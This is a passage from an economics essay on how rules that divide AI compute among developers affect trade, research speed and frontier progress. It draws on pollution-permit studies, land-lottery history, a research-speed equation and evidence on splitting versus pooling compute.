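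B may also refuse to sell because it could lose customers if A trains a better model. If each unit A gains costs B 0.20 in lost business, B will want at least 0.20 more than the unit is worth to it. This has the same effect as a trading cost of 0.20, so the equal division would survive even without brokers' fees or paperwork.

A government can also block sales that sellers want to make. The American licensing rules for data centres that serve Chinese companies can stop a trade however much the buyer offers. If A and B are in different countries and officials reject every application, the bottom row of the table applies.

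Developers will be less willing to sell if a sale reduces next year's entitlement. The American Nitrogen Oxide Budget Program, for example, based a company's permits in one period on its production in the previous one. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes allowances that would have a similar effect, since they follow each company's output.

Suppose each unit B sells now reduces its entitlement next year by half a unit, while A, as a newcomer to the scheme, gains no future entitlement by using that unit. At the free-trade price, B loses about 0.08 per unit sold and will demand that much more. If A instead gained the half unit that B lost, it would be willing to pay 0.08 more, and A would still end with 90 units. Future entitlements therefore needn't change the final division unless the rule treats buyer and seller differently.

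The totals in the table change much less than A's final share. When A and B start with equal shares and B sets the price, A ends up with five fewer units than under free trade, but total value falls by less than 1%. The loss is small because, near the best division, the units left untraded are worth almost as much to B as to A. A moderately bad market could therefore leave the final division clearly dependent on the initial allocation without reducing total value much.

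### The highest bidder and the frontier

In the example, value means whatever a developer will pay for, which isn't necessarily progress at the frontier. A developer may bid high for compute to serve millions of customers with its existing models.

Suppose that A makes its money from such customers and B has the better researchers. With k units of compute, A adds √k to progress at the frontier and B adds 3√k. If their contributions add up, the free-trade division of 90/10 produces 19.0 units of progress. Without trade, the equal division would produce 28.3 and the 10/90 division that favours B would produce 31.6. Trade still makes the starting point irrelevant, but it sends most of the compute to the developer that advances the frontier less with the same amount of compute.

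B may be unable to outbid A, because it can't necessarily charge for all the progress it makes. *AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that once academics and small companies publish new research, the leading developers adopt it and apply it at larger scale. B would then base its bid only on the part of the benefit it expected to keep.

Trade can still get compute to B's researchers. Investors who expect B's research to pay off can lend it the money to bid, and A can hire B's researchers or buy the company. The leading developers also do a great deal of research themselves, so the highest bidders may often be strong researchers too. Whether the market allocates compute well depends mainly on how much of a discovery's value the discoverer can keep. If discoverers keep most of the value, a free market sends compute roughly where it will advance the frontier. If they keep very little, a regulator who could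 identify the best researchers might do better by giving them compute that they weren't allowed to sell.

### Evidence from pollution permits

Economists have tested the independence property in markets for pollution permits. In those markets, the cap determines total emissions, so if trade fails, the air is still as clean as the government intended and only the cost is higher. A market in compute lacks this advantage because the pace of AI depends on what each holder does with its share. A failure of trade could therefore change that pace, which the rule was meant to leave alone.

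The test is hard because regulators usually give more permits to companies that already pollute more, and those companies would probably have kept polluting more anyway. Fowlie and Perloff's research on RECLAIM, a permit market that began in the Los Angeles area in 1994, shows how misleading the correlation between permits and emissions can be. *The Effect of Pollution Permit Allocations on Firm-Level Emissions* (Fowlie and Perloff, 2004) concluded that permits affected emissions, especially at companies with high transaction costs. Their later work used an unusual feature of the same market and reached a different conclusion.

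RECLAIM gave factories, power stations and other sites free permits to emit nitrogen oxides, and cut the number each year. To prevent a rush of trading at the end of the year, regulators randomly assigned each site to one of two calendars. Sites on one calendar had their permits cut every January, and sites on the other every July. In the first half of each year, the July group therefore had about 13% more permits than it would have had on the January calendar.

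Fowlie and Perloff used quarterly data on 360 sites from 1994 to 2003. An ordinary comparison that allowed for lasting differences between sites linked 10% more permits to 4–5% more emissions. When they used only the differences in permits due to the random calendars, they found no detectable effect. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out an economically significant effect, according to J-PAL's summary of the published study, *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*.

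Each site also received the same number of permits over the whole programme whichever calendar it was on, so the study compared differences in timing, not in lasting wealth. Fowlie and Perloff acknowledge that they couldn't test whether larger allocations changed long-run decisions or helped anyone gain market power. The total cap probably didn't bind until 1998 or 1999, so for the first few years many sites had spare permits and no reason to respond to a few more. The result is good evidence that a temporary surplus of permits needn't raise emissions, but weaker evidence about a division as lopsided as 85% to one developer.

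Some power companies in the same market appear to have exercised market power during California's electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001, using their permit purchases to push up the price of electricity, according to research by Jonathan Kolstad and Frank Wolak that Fowlie and Perloff cite. Several sites couldn't get enough permits to cover their emissions. Regulators removed the power companies from the market in 2001.

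Zaklan (2021), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, studied a larger and more lasting change. European power producers received free carbon permits until 2013, when most had to start buying them. Ten countries, mainly in eastern Europe, could keep giving some away, and eight did. Zaklan used data from 2009 to 2017 to compare 304 companies that lost their free permits with 81 that could still receive some.

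If free permits encouraged companies to pollute, companies that lost them should have cut their emissions. After matching similar companies, Zaklan estimated that emissions fell by 5% to 8%, but the margin of error included zero. He also found that the companies mainly bought permits to replace those they had lost, as the independence property predicts. A moderate effect on emissions remains possible, but this is better evidence than RECLAIM's because the companies lost their free permits for years rather than months.

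The smallest quarter of companies, however, reduced their emissions by roughly 14% to 19% and did not buy significantly more permits. Zaklan suggests that trading costs were too high for them, or that losing free permits made them concentrate on cutting emissions. He cites an estimate that trading cost between €0.50 and €1.50 per permit. The evidence on small companies is only suggestive, since the matched sample had 62 of them, and together they produced less than 1% of the sector's emissions.

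That last figure may be much less reassuring for compute. Small power companies account for little of total carbon emissions, but small AI laboratories may produce more new ideas than their share of compute would suggest. If high trading costs stopped a few of them from renting chips, the market could look efficient by volume even though discoveries were lost.

### Georgia's land lotteries

Bleakley and Ferrie studied a land market that took more than a century to undo the original division, even though owners could trade from the first day. In the early nineteenth century, the state of Georgia distributed almost three quarters of its territory to white settlers in eight lotteries, after expelling the Creek and Cherokee peoples. Surveyors divided the land into a grid before each lottery. Plots were the same size within each wave, but sizes differed between waves. Winners could sell their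 plots without even visiting them.

Trade did not quickly correct the surveyors' choices. Farms on either side of a boundary between two grids continued to differ in size. Ten to thirty years after a lottery, more than a third of farms were still exactly the original size, and almost half of the rest were simple multiples or fractions of it, such as double or half. Bleakley and Ferrie also compared counties inside the lottery area with neighbouring ones that had opened their land in other ways. Plot size predicted average farm size almost one for one for 50 to 80 years, and the effect disappeared only after 150 years.

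The mistake was expensive while it lasted. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that land values in the lottery area were about 20% lower in 1880 than they would have been with better farm sizes. (These are results from a draft that they described as preliminary.)

Geography explains much of the delay. A farmer who wanted a bigger farm needed adjoining land, which only a few neighbours could sell. If they were all working their own plots, the farm could grow only if one of those families moved away. Changing the average farm size meant rearranging the whole district. A power company, by contrast, can use a carbon permit from anyone in Europe.

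Compute shares features with both. A developer running many small experiments can rent chips in several places, much as a power company buys permits from several sellers. A very large training run needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, ideally on one site. If a rule spread 200,000 chips over twenty owners in twenty cities, a developer could rent all of them and still not have the equivalent of one large data centre. Trade would therefore correct a bad initial division of compute more easily for small experiments than for the largest training runs.

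Early divisions of land can also have lasting effects by discouraging investment. *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States* (Smith, 2024) compares places where a checkerboard formula for distributing land led, largely by chance, to different concentrations of ownership. Past concentration reduced modern land values by 4.5% and the value of fixed capital by 23%. These effects are between 23% and 64% of their historical size, so about 150 years of trade and investment have narrowed the gap without closing it. Smith argues that large owners rented their land to tenants for a share of the crop, which discouraged investment.

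A rental market in compute could have a milder version of this problem. A developer that rents a cluster for a year has little reason to pay for improvements that will outlast its contract. But chips become obsolete much faster than farmland, and new ones quickly outnumber those in any initial allocation. Georgia shows that legal resale can be very slow, but we can't use its 150 years to estimate how long a division of chips would last. AI changes so quickly that even a two-year delay might matter.

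### Renting from a rival

Some AI developers rent compute from their rivals. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to rent capacity from Google's cloud business, and in October Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPU chips, although Google DeepMind makes competing models. Google could have kept these chips for its own researchers but apparently expected to earn more by renting them out.

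These deals suggest that rivals will not always refuse to deal with one another, but they are not a clean test. Google owns part of Anthropic and so gains if Anthropic succeeds. A customer Google turned away could also go to Amazon or Microsoft, so a refusal might have cost Google the revenue without holding its rival back. If a rule gave one developer most of the world's chips, that developer's refusal to deal would hold rivals back much more.

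Google's cloud business also existed long before these contracts. A developer that received its first large allocation under a treaty might have no sales staff, no billing system and no way to keep a customer's model secret from its own engineers. It would have to set these up, or hire a cloud company to do so, before it could rent out any compute.

A planned public market for compute would make such trades much easier. In 2025 Paul Milgrom's company, Auctionomics, joined with OneChronos, which builds electronic exchanges, to design it. Milgrom, a Nobel laureate, is best known for auctions of radio spectrum. Salmon reported in September that the two companies were hinting at an imminent launch.

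Their exchange would use combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid for packages. A developer could offer one price for a thousand Nvidia B200 chips for an uninterrupted week, a lower price for the same hours in pieces, and another for a larger number of older H100s. AI agents would turn instructions in ordinary English into detailed bids. The auction would then search for the most valuable combination of bids across all the chips and hours on offer.

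This would address two of the obstacles to trade. Buyers would no longer have to phone one supplier after another, and any developer with idle chips could become a seller, which would weaken the market power of the largest owners. OneChronos's chief executive, Kelly Littlepage, argues that the ability to resell compute would also make buying it less risky. Futures contracts, which fix a price today for compute delivered later, could help developers plan, but developers that investors don't trust would still struggle to buy them.

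An exchange would do much less to stop a seller from holding back a particular rival, or a government from holding back another country. Anonymous bidding might keep sellers from singling out rivals, but export officials need to know who the customer is. A market that checked every buyer's nationality could work smoothly within a group of allied countries and still leave the export rule's division between that group and everyone else unchanged.

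The wording of an entitlement affects how well an exchange could work. Bleakley and Ferrie describe a proposal by Milgrom and colleagues to treat a broadcaster's licence as a right to a certain amount of bandwidth instead of to particular frequencies, so that no single broadcaster could block a rearrangement of the airwaves by refusing to move. A compute rule could similarly grant each developer a quantity of computing and let the exchange decide which chips would supply it. A developer that needed 100,000 linked chips could then get them in one place, and the owners of small shares there could get the same amount of computing elsewhere.

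## How a developer's share of compute turns into progress

When trade fails, some developers have to do research with less compute than they would have bought. A developer with a quarter of the compute might work a quarter as fast, half as fast, or almost as fast as before if its researchers choose their experiments well. How a division of compute affects the frontier depends heavily on which of these is closest to the truth.

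### An equation for the speed of research

Several economic papers from late 2026 on "pacing", or deliberately slowing, frontier AI use the same equation. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes it in this form:

speed of F = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the capability of the developer's best model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the speed of F is how much F rises per month. K is the developer's total compute and x is the share that goes to research, so xK is the compute used to make models more capable. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, roughly the percentage by which research speeds up when research compute rises by one percent. Research productivity, φ(F), is how fast research goes with a given amount of compute and the help of a model of capability F. It rises with F because better models do more of the research.

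Gan sets ε at 1/2, which makes speed proportional to the square root of research compute. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed, and halving it reduces the speed by 29%. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so the term (xK)^ε, which Gan calls research capacity, doubles every twelve months.

The scale starts at an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends at one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer at "full speed", with half its compute in research, covers this scale in 18 months. Over that time its compute grows eightfold and φ rises tenfold, so its research is 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The developer covers the second half of the scale in the last three months.

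These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan says they "are not estimates". The 18 months is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the overall level of φ to reproduce it. The elasticity and the tenfold rise in φ are illustrative. The growth of compute has more support, since training compute for machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) use the same equation with the same values, so their agreement with Gan is not independent evidence. The equation can still be used to work out what would follow from a given elasticity.

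### Why only accumulated capacity matters

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides both sides of the equation by φ(F) and adds them up over time. The result is

∫₀ᶠ dv/φ(v) = ∫₀ᵗ (xK)^ε ds

where the first integral runs up to capability F and the second up to month t. The left side is the research capacity that a milestone requires, and it depends only on the milestone. The right side is the capacity that the developer has accumulated so far. The developer reaches the milestone in the month when the two become equal.

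We can measure capacity in months of research at the developer's starting speed, excluding the help from better models, which φ already includes. At full speed, the developer accumulates 31.7 such months in 18 calendar months because its compute keeps growing. The last milestone therefore requires 31.7 months of capacity, whether the developer accumulates them steadily or does most of the research later.

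Because compute grows, a developer that starts late can follow the same path with a much smaller share of its compute. Suppose a developer does no capability research for a year. Its compute quadruples in that time, so an eighth of its new total equals half of the old one. If it then uses an eighth of its compute for research, it has as much research compute each month as a full-speed developer had a year earlier. It reaches every milestone twelve months late, even if it copies nothing from anyone, and has the other seven eighths free for other work.

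### A share cut from 50 to 12.5 percent

Suppose a rule reduces a developer's research share from 50% to 12.5% at the outset. If ε is 1/2, the developer then progresses half as fast as it would have without the rule, at any given capability and date. Taking away three quarters of the developer's compute while leaving the share at 50% would have the same effect, because only the product xK enters the equation.

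If compute keeps doubling every six months, it reaches the last milestone in the month t that satisfies

2^(t/12) − 1 = 2 × (2^(18/12) − 1)

This gives t = 26.6, so the milestone slips from month 18 to about month 27. The developer needs less than twice as long because it does the later part of its research with more compute.

The delay never exceeds 12 months, however distant the milestone. From month 12 onwards, the developer has as much research compute as it would have had a year earlier with a 50% share. It therefore does at least as well as a developer that follows the 50% path a year late, and it also benefits from the research it did in the first year.

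If total compute is frozen, nothing makes up for the smaller share, so the developer accumulates capacity at half the speed for as long as the rule lasts, and every waiting time doubles. Each row of the table is for a milestone that a developer with a 50% share would reach in the month given, and compares developers with the same total compute.

| Month reached with 50% | Month with 12.5%, compute doubling every six months | Delay in months | Month with 12.5%, compute frozen | Delay in months |
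|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 19.0 | 7.0 | 24 | 12 |
| 18 | 26.6 | 8.6 | 36 | 18 |
| 36 | 46.9 | 10.9 | 72 | 36 |
| 60 | 71.7 | 11.7 | 120 | 60 |

(The table is illustrative arithmetic from Gan's equation. Its last two rows go beyond the end of Gan's scenario and assume that φ eventually rises more slowly. If φ kept rising tenfold with each unit of F, capability at full speed would become infinite in month 19.)

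A smaller share causes a bounded delay when compute grows and a lower rate of progress when it is frozen. The freeze itself also adds delay. With the same φ, a developer whose compute stopped growing at the outset would need 31.7 months to reach the last milestone even with a 50% share, and 63.3 months with 12.5%. Of the delay at 12.5%, the freeze would account for the first 13.7 months and the smaller share for the other 31.7.

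A temporary division does much less harm. If the developer gets its full share back after six months and compute keeps growing, it reaches the last milestone 1.2 months late. The delay then shrinks to under two weeks by the milestone due in month 36, because a few lost months of early research are small compared with what the developer can do later. If compute doesn't grow, the developer stays three months late at every later milestone.

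The delay from a permanent cut in compute is always less than the time compute takes to grow by the factor of the cut. The limit here is 12 months because the cut is fourfold and compute that doubles every six months takes a year to grow fourfold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every seven months, which would make the limit 14 months. If a treaty let total compute double only every two years, the limit would be four years. The more a cap slows the growth of total compute, therefore, the more the division of compute matters.

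*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, and finds that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Under this relationship, dividing compute would not change long-run growth if everyone's compute kept growing at the old rate, but a cap that halved compute growth would halve the horizon's growth. The causal claim comes from the model's assumptions, however, because OpenAI's time horizon and research compute both rose steadily from 2018 to 2025, and this alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

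The equation also gives a first estimate for the four developers who divide four million chips. Suppose that each starts at the bottom of Gan's scale, that they learn nothing from one another, and that all their stocks double every six months. A developer with a million chips reaches the last milestone in month 18, and one with 3.4 million reaches it in month 12. The developer with 3.4 million can never be more than 10.6 months ahead of where it would be under an equal division, and one with 200,000 can never be more than 14 months behind. The frontier advances faster under the unequal division here because it depends entirely on the developer with the most chips, which need not be true when several developers contribute to the same progress.

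### How much depends on the elasticity

Research speed might respond much more or much less to compute than the square root implies. The next table repeats the cut from 50% to 12.5% with other elasticities. In every row, φ is set so that a developer with a 50% share reaches the last milestone in month 18.

| Elasticity ε | Speed after the cut | Last milestone, compute doubling every six months | Last milestone, compute frozen |
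|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | month 29.1 | month 72 |
| 0.5 | 50% | month 26.6 | month 36 |
| 0.25 | 71% | month 23.4 | month 25.5 |
| 0.1 | 87% | month 20.4 | month 20.7 |

(Illustrative arithmetic on the stated assumptions.)

The 12-month limit is the same in every row where compute grows, because the late-starter argument doesn't involve the elasticity ε. With growing compute, a mistake about ε therefore moves the last milestone by at most nine months. With frozen compute, the milestone could come in month 21 or month 72, depending on ε. The elasticity matters most under a total cap, but the historical evidence is weakest for that case, since compute has grown rapidly throughout the period researchers can study.

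Budgets offer a rough way to estimate the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a developer spends each dollar where it helps most, the elasticity of its research effort with respect to an input equals that input's share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, the elasticity would be about two thirds. Parallel experiments that duplicate one another would lower it, so one half is a plausible guess. But this method applies only to small changes in a developer's present mix of staff and chips, so it would not cover the loss of three quarters of its compute.

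### Whether researchers can replace compute

Gan's equation has no separate term for researchers. If good researchers can make up for missing experiments, a developer short of compute can hire more of them or design its experiments more carefully, and a large cut in compute will hurt it less than the square root implies. If every promising idea needs an expensive test, extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

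Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They mainly wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes staff numbers, wages, the amount of compute used for training and the rental price of compute.

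They also estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is different from ε and measures the percentage by which companies increase compute per employee when wages rise one percent relative to the price of compute. If σ is above one, compute and researchers are substitutes, so plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back research. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

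In Whitfill and Wu's first model, research depends on researchers and the raw amount of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies used far more of it per employee. The model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes in this model.

The second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The largest models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The model's estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace large experiments at all.

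The two answers have very different implications for a developer that loses three quarters of its research compute and keeps all its researchers. Suppose the two inputs are equally important to begin with. With σ at 2.58, research effort falls to 58% of its former level. With σ at 1 it falls to 50%, the same as in Gan's equation, and with σ at zero it falls to 25%. If speed is proportional to effort and total compute is frozen, the developer then waits 1.7, 2 or 4 times as long for each milestone. (This is illustrative arithmetic using Whitfill and Wu's formula. In the last case, the size of a useful experiment stays the same when the developer's compute falls.)

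The second model describes research more realistically, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, but its estimate is less trustworthy. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second model's estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". A 2025 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for research as for training in 2024. A constant error in the ratio would not distort the estimates of σ, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would.

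The first model's answer is also not very secure. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulates AI research using a similar number, drawn from between 0 and 0.83. The simulation covers only the compute for running AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training, where a shortage may matter most.

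Developers could answer the question much better than outsiders. They could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress, although Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answer about compute would come close to measuring ε, since an elasticity of one half implies 41% more progress from twice the compute. However, managers who want more chips may exaggerate how much compute would help.

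### Better algorithms at larger scale

Gan's equation also leaves out the possibility that a new method helps a developer with a lot of compute more than one with little. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs for the same result. By this measure, Anson Ho and colleagues earlier estimated that language models improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If the gain were equally large at every scale, any developer that knew the latest methods would have received all of it, however few chips it owned.

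In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. Including other researchers' estimates for methods they didn't test brings the total at small scale to less than a hundredfold.

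They then trained models of different sizes to find where the remaining gain might have come from. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed less compute than the older LSTM design, and its advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to a large 2023 training run, the advantage was 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data, contributed another 3.7-fold at that size.

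Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 scale, and those two changes make up 88% of it, measured logarithmically. With training runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, they calculate that progress over the decade could have been as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

This weakens one way developers with few chips might keep up. In the first section, a method that halved the compute needed for a job gave the three smaller developers the equivalent of 400,000 chips each. If the method saves half the compute only in very large training runs, they may gain much less from it. Small experiments may also fail to show which ideas are worth pursuing, since a method that helps little in a small model can help a lot in a large one. In that case, a developer with a limit on the size of any single training run couldn't fully make up for it by doing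 thousands of small ones.

Under a total cap, algorithmic progress might slow. Much of the measured gain came from using existing methods at larger scale, where their advantage is greater. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of increasingly large transformers can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with other recent transformers. With fixed compute, progress would have to come from discovering better methods. Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. If some of the algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, that part would also disappear under a cap.

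The experiments behind these conclusions were very small, however. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and their result for 2023 is an extrapolation to runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations. The exact multiple is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled, but the two changes still account for most of the gain when that estimate varies by 25% in either direction. The study also stops at 2023, before developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily to train models that reason at length. In its main estimate of algorithmic progress, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead assumes that a new method helps equally at every scale, and it leaves a direct test of this assumption for future work.

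Researchers may also have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute were fixed, they would have good reason to look for other methods. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several possibilities, including better predictions from small experiments, experiments that use less compute, AI approaches that depend less on compute, and advances that need no experiments. It still predicts that research would yield less under fixed compute than past data suggest, because those data come from years when compute grew rapidly, and some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips.

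## One large project or many small ones

The analysis so far has assumed that each developer does its research alone, but in practice developers read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. A rule for splitting a fixed total of compute also determines how many separate groups look for new ideas. One project with all the compute can run bigger experiments, but several smaller ones may discover more in total if enough of each project's findings are new to the others and reach them.

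### Equal shares

Suppose N developers divide a fixed amount of research compute K equally. With a research elasticity of ε, one project with all the compute would work at a speed proportional to K^ε, and each of the N developers works at a speed proportional to (K/N)^ε. If they learn nothing from one another, the frontier moves at this fraction of the pooled speed:

(K/N)^ε / K^ε = N^(−ε)

With four developers and an elasticity of one half, that is half the pooled speed.

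At the other extreme, every finding is new and every developer can use it immediately. Each developer then benefits from the research of all N, and the frontier moves at N × N^(−ε) = N^(1−ε) times the pooled speed. With ε = 0.5, four developers would be twice as fast as one project with the same total compute.

Most cases lie in between. Let s be the fraction of each rival's work that is both new to a developer and usable by it. The developer gets all of its own work and a fraction s of the work of N − 1 rivals, so

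speed relative to pooling = N^(−ε) × (1 + s(N − 1))

Splitting beats pooling when this is more than 1, which means

s > (N^ε − 1) / (N − 1)

With four developers and an elasticity of one half, the break-even value of s is one third. It would be 14% if the elasticity were a quarter and 51% if it were two thirds. If the elasticity stays at one half, the break-even value falls from 41% for two developers to 25% for nine and 9% for a hundred. But s would probably fall too, because the hundredth developer would find it harder than the second to do something that nobody else is doing.

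In the example of the four million chips, four isolated developers with a million each reach the end of Gan's capability scale in month 18. One project with all four million would get there in month 11.2, and four developers who shared everything in month 6.5. While total compute keeps doubling every six months, the delay from isolation never exceeds the 12 months already calculated for a fourfold cut. If the total is frozen, they stay at half the pooled speed for as long as the division lasts. (These dates, and the other calculations below, are illustrative arithmetic on the stated assumptions.)

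### Unequal shares

Suppose the developers have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the compute. Without sharing, the largest works at √0.6, or 77%, of the pooled speed. The others work at 45%, 32% and 32%, and contribute nothing to the frontier. The frontier therefore advances much faster than it would under an equal split, where each developer works at 50%.

With sharing, the smaller developers' work starts to contribute to progress. The table gives the leading developer's speed as a percentage of the pooled speed. The 85/5/5/5 split is the lopsided case from the first section.

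| New and usable fraction of rivals' work (s) | 85/5/5/5 | 60/20/10/10 | 25/25/25/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 77 | 50 |
| 20% | 106 | 99 | 80 |
| One third | 115 | 113 | 100 |
| 50% | 126 | 131 | 125 |
| 80% | 146 | 164 | 170 |
| 100% | 159 | 185 | 200 |

The best division becomes more equal as developers learn more from one another. Of the four options, pooling is best when s is below about 12%, the 85% split from there to 36%, the 60% split up to 65%, and equal shares above that. Given the five holdings Epoch AI estimated for December 2025 and the same research share for every developer, merging the developers would speed up the frontier only if s were below about 28%.

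These figures describe developers that start out equal. In an unequal split, the smaller developers soon fall behind, and the leader will already know much of what they discover. The value of s is therefore likely to be lower in the first two columns than in the last, so the table probably makes unequal splits look somewhat better than they are.

### Where the diminishing returns come from

The result that four developers who share everything are twice as fast as one project is suspicious, because the project's managers could divide it into four independent teams, let them share everything, and double its speed without buying more chips. If they can do that, the elasticity for the whole project was not one half. The doubling is real only if something inside a large organisation keeps it from working like four independent teams, such as slow approvals or a director who insists that everyone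 pursue the same idea.

Diminishing returns may instead come from the research itself. If the field has only a few good ideas to test at any time, extra teams will repeat one another's work whether they belong to one company or four. We can allow for both sources of diminishing returns by giving each developer an elasticity of a for its own work and the field an elasticity of b for everyone's work combined, with a × b = ε. With equal shares and full sharing, the frontier moves at N^(b−ε) times the pooled speed, and the break-even value of s becomes (N^a − 1)/(N − 1).

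| Source of diminishing returns, with ε = 1/2 | a | b | Speed of four developers with full sharing | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits inside each developer | 0.5 | 1 | 200% | 33% |
| Both equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 133% | 56% |
| Duplication across the field | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, splitting compute can at best match pooling it, and any secrecy makes splitting slower. An estimate of ε alone therefore isn't enough to decide whether to split compute. Whitfill and Wu's equation, for example, includes a penalty for parallel research, but each company in it improves only its own algorithms. The equation can't distinguish ideas a company has already tried from those its rivals have tried.

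*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes limits of both kinds. Doubling the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, since it can do the same things twice, but a second copy of the same discovery is nearly worthless. Some experiments also have steps that must follow one another, and more chips won't shorten them. Four developers would face the same wait as one project. Coordination limits, however, can depend on how researchers are divided. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can plan work that doesn't overlap and then combine their results. If one organisation can coordinate only half of its researchers, splitting it in two might put the rest to work, provided that the two halves can still use each other's findings.

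Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of coordinating them. Automation could make a very large project easier to manage, because AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share their code and experiment logs immediately. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. In Trammell's example, quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. A single project that relies on one model could therefore miss ideas that a rival's model would find.

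*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models open publication by averaging the developers' published research instead of adding it up, so three developers who publish everything advance no faster than one of them would alone. This is equivalent to setting s to zero, which is even less favourable to splitting than the bottom row of the table. The paper averages research to isolate developers' incentives, so its result is not evidence that shared research is useless.

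### How much rivals add to one another's work

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers indirect evidence on s by dividing progress in language models into the effects of scale, advances that all developers share, techniques that one developer keeps to itself, and differences between individual models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. Shared advances and proprietary techniques were equally important to such gains in efficiency. At the frontier, proprietary techniques mattered less.

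If each of N equal developers releases a fraction s of its work, each has sN units of shared progress and 1 − s units of its own. These are in equal balance when s = 1/(N + 1), or 20% for four developers. With an elasticity of one half, this value of s is below the break-even value for any number of developers, and four developers would progress at 80% of the pooled speed. To match the pooled speed, they would have to share enough that proprietary work made up only a third of each one's progress.

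This conversion is rough. Universities publish some of the shared advances, and a pooled project could use those too. Some methods may also look shared only because several developers discovered them independently. Both would make the true s lower than 20%. The true s could also be higher, because a technique that is secret this year may be common knowledge next year. The equal balance applies to models behind the frontier. Proprietary techniques play a smaller role at the frontier, which could mean that rivals there know much the same things, or just that scale matters more.

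Competition can also make developers duplicate work that a single project would avoid. *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments* (Bulut and Moschini, 2005) reports that in economic models of patent races, rivals choose research projects that are too similar. Suppose method A has a 60% chance of working and method B has an independent 25% chance, and two developers each have enough compute to try one. If both succeed, they split the prize. A developer whose rival has chosen A can expect 30% of the prize by also choosing A, but only 17.5% by choosing B. Both therefore choose A, and the chance that anyone succeeds is 60%. A single project that tried both methods would have a 70% chance.

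The single project gets this benefit only if its managers give compute to method B. A director who is sure method A will work may give it all the compute, whereas independent developers may disagree about which method is better. The case for many developers is therefore strongest when nobody knows which approach will work and a central committee would probably back only one.

Researchers could measure some of this directly. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, to see when extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. The same test could compare one group of a thousand agents with four groups of 250, some isolated and some allowed to exchange results. Researchers could then estimate s and the speed lost by splitting, but only for experiments much smaller than those at the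 frontier.

### The smallest useful project

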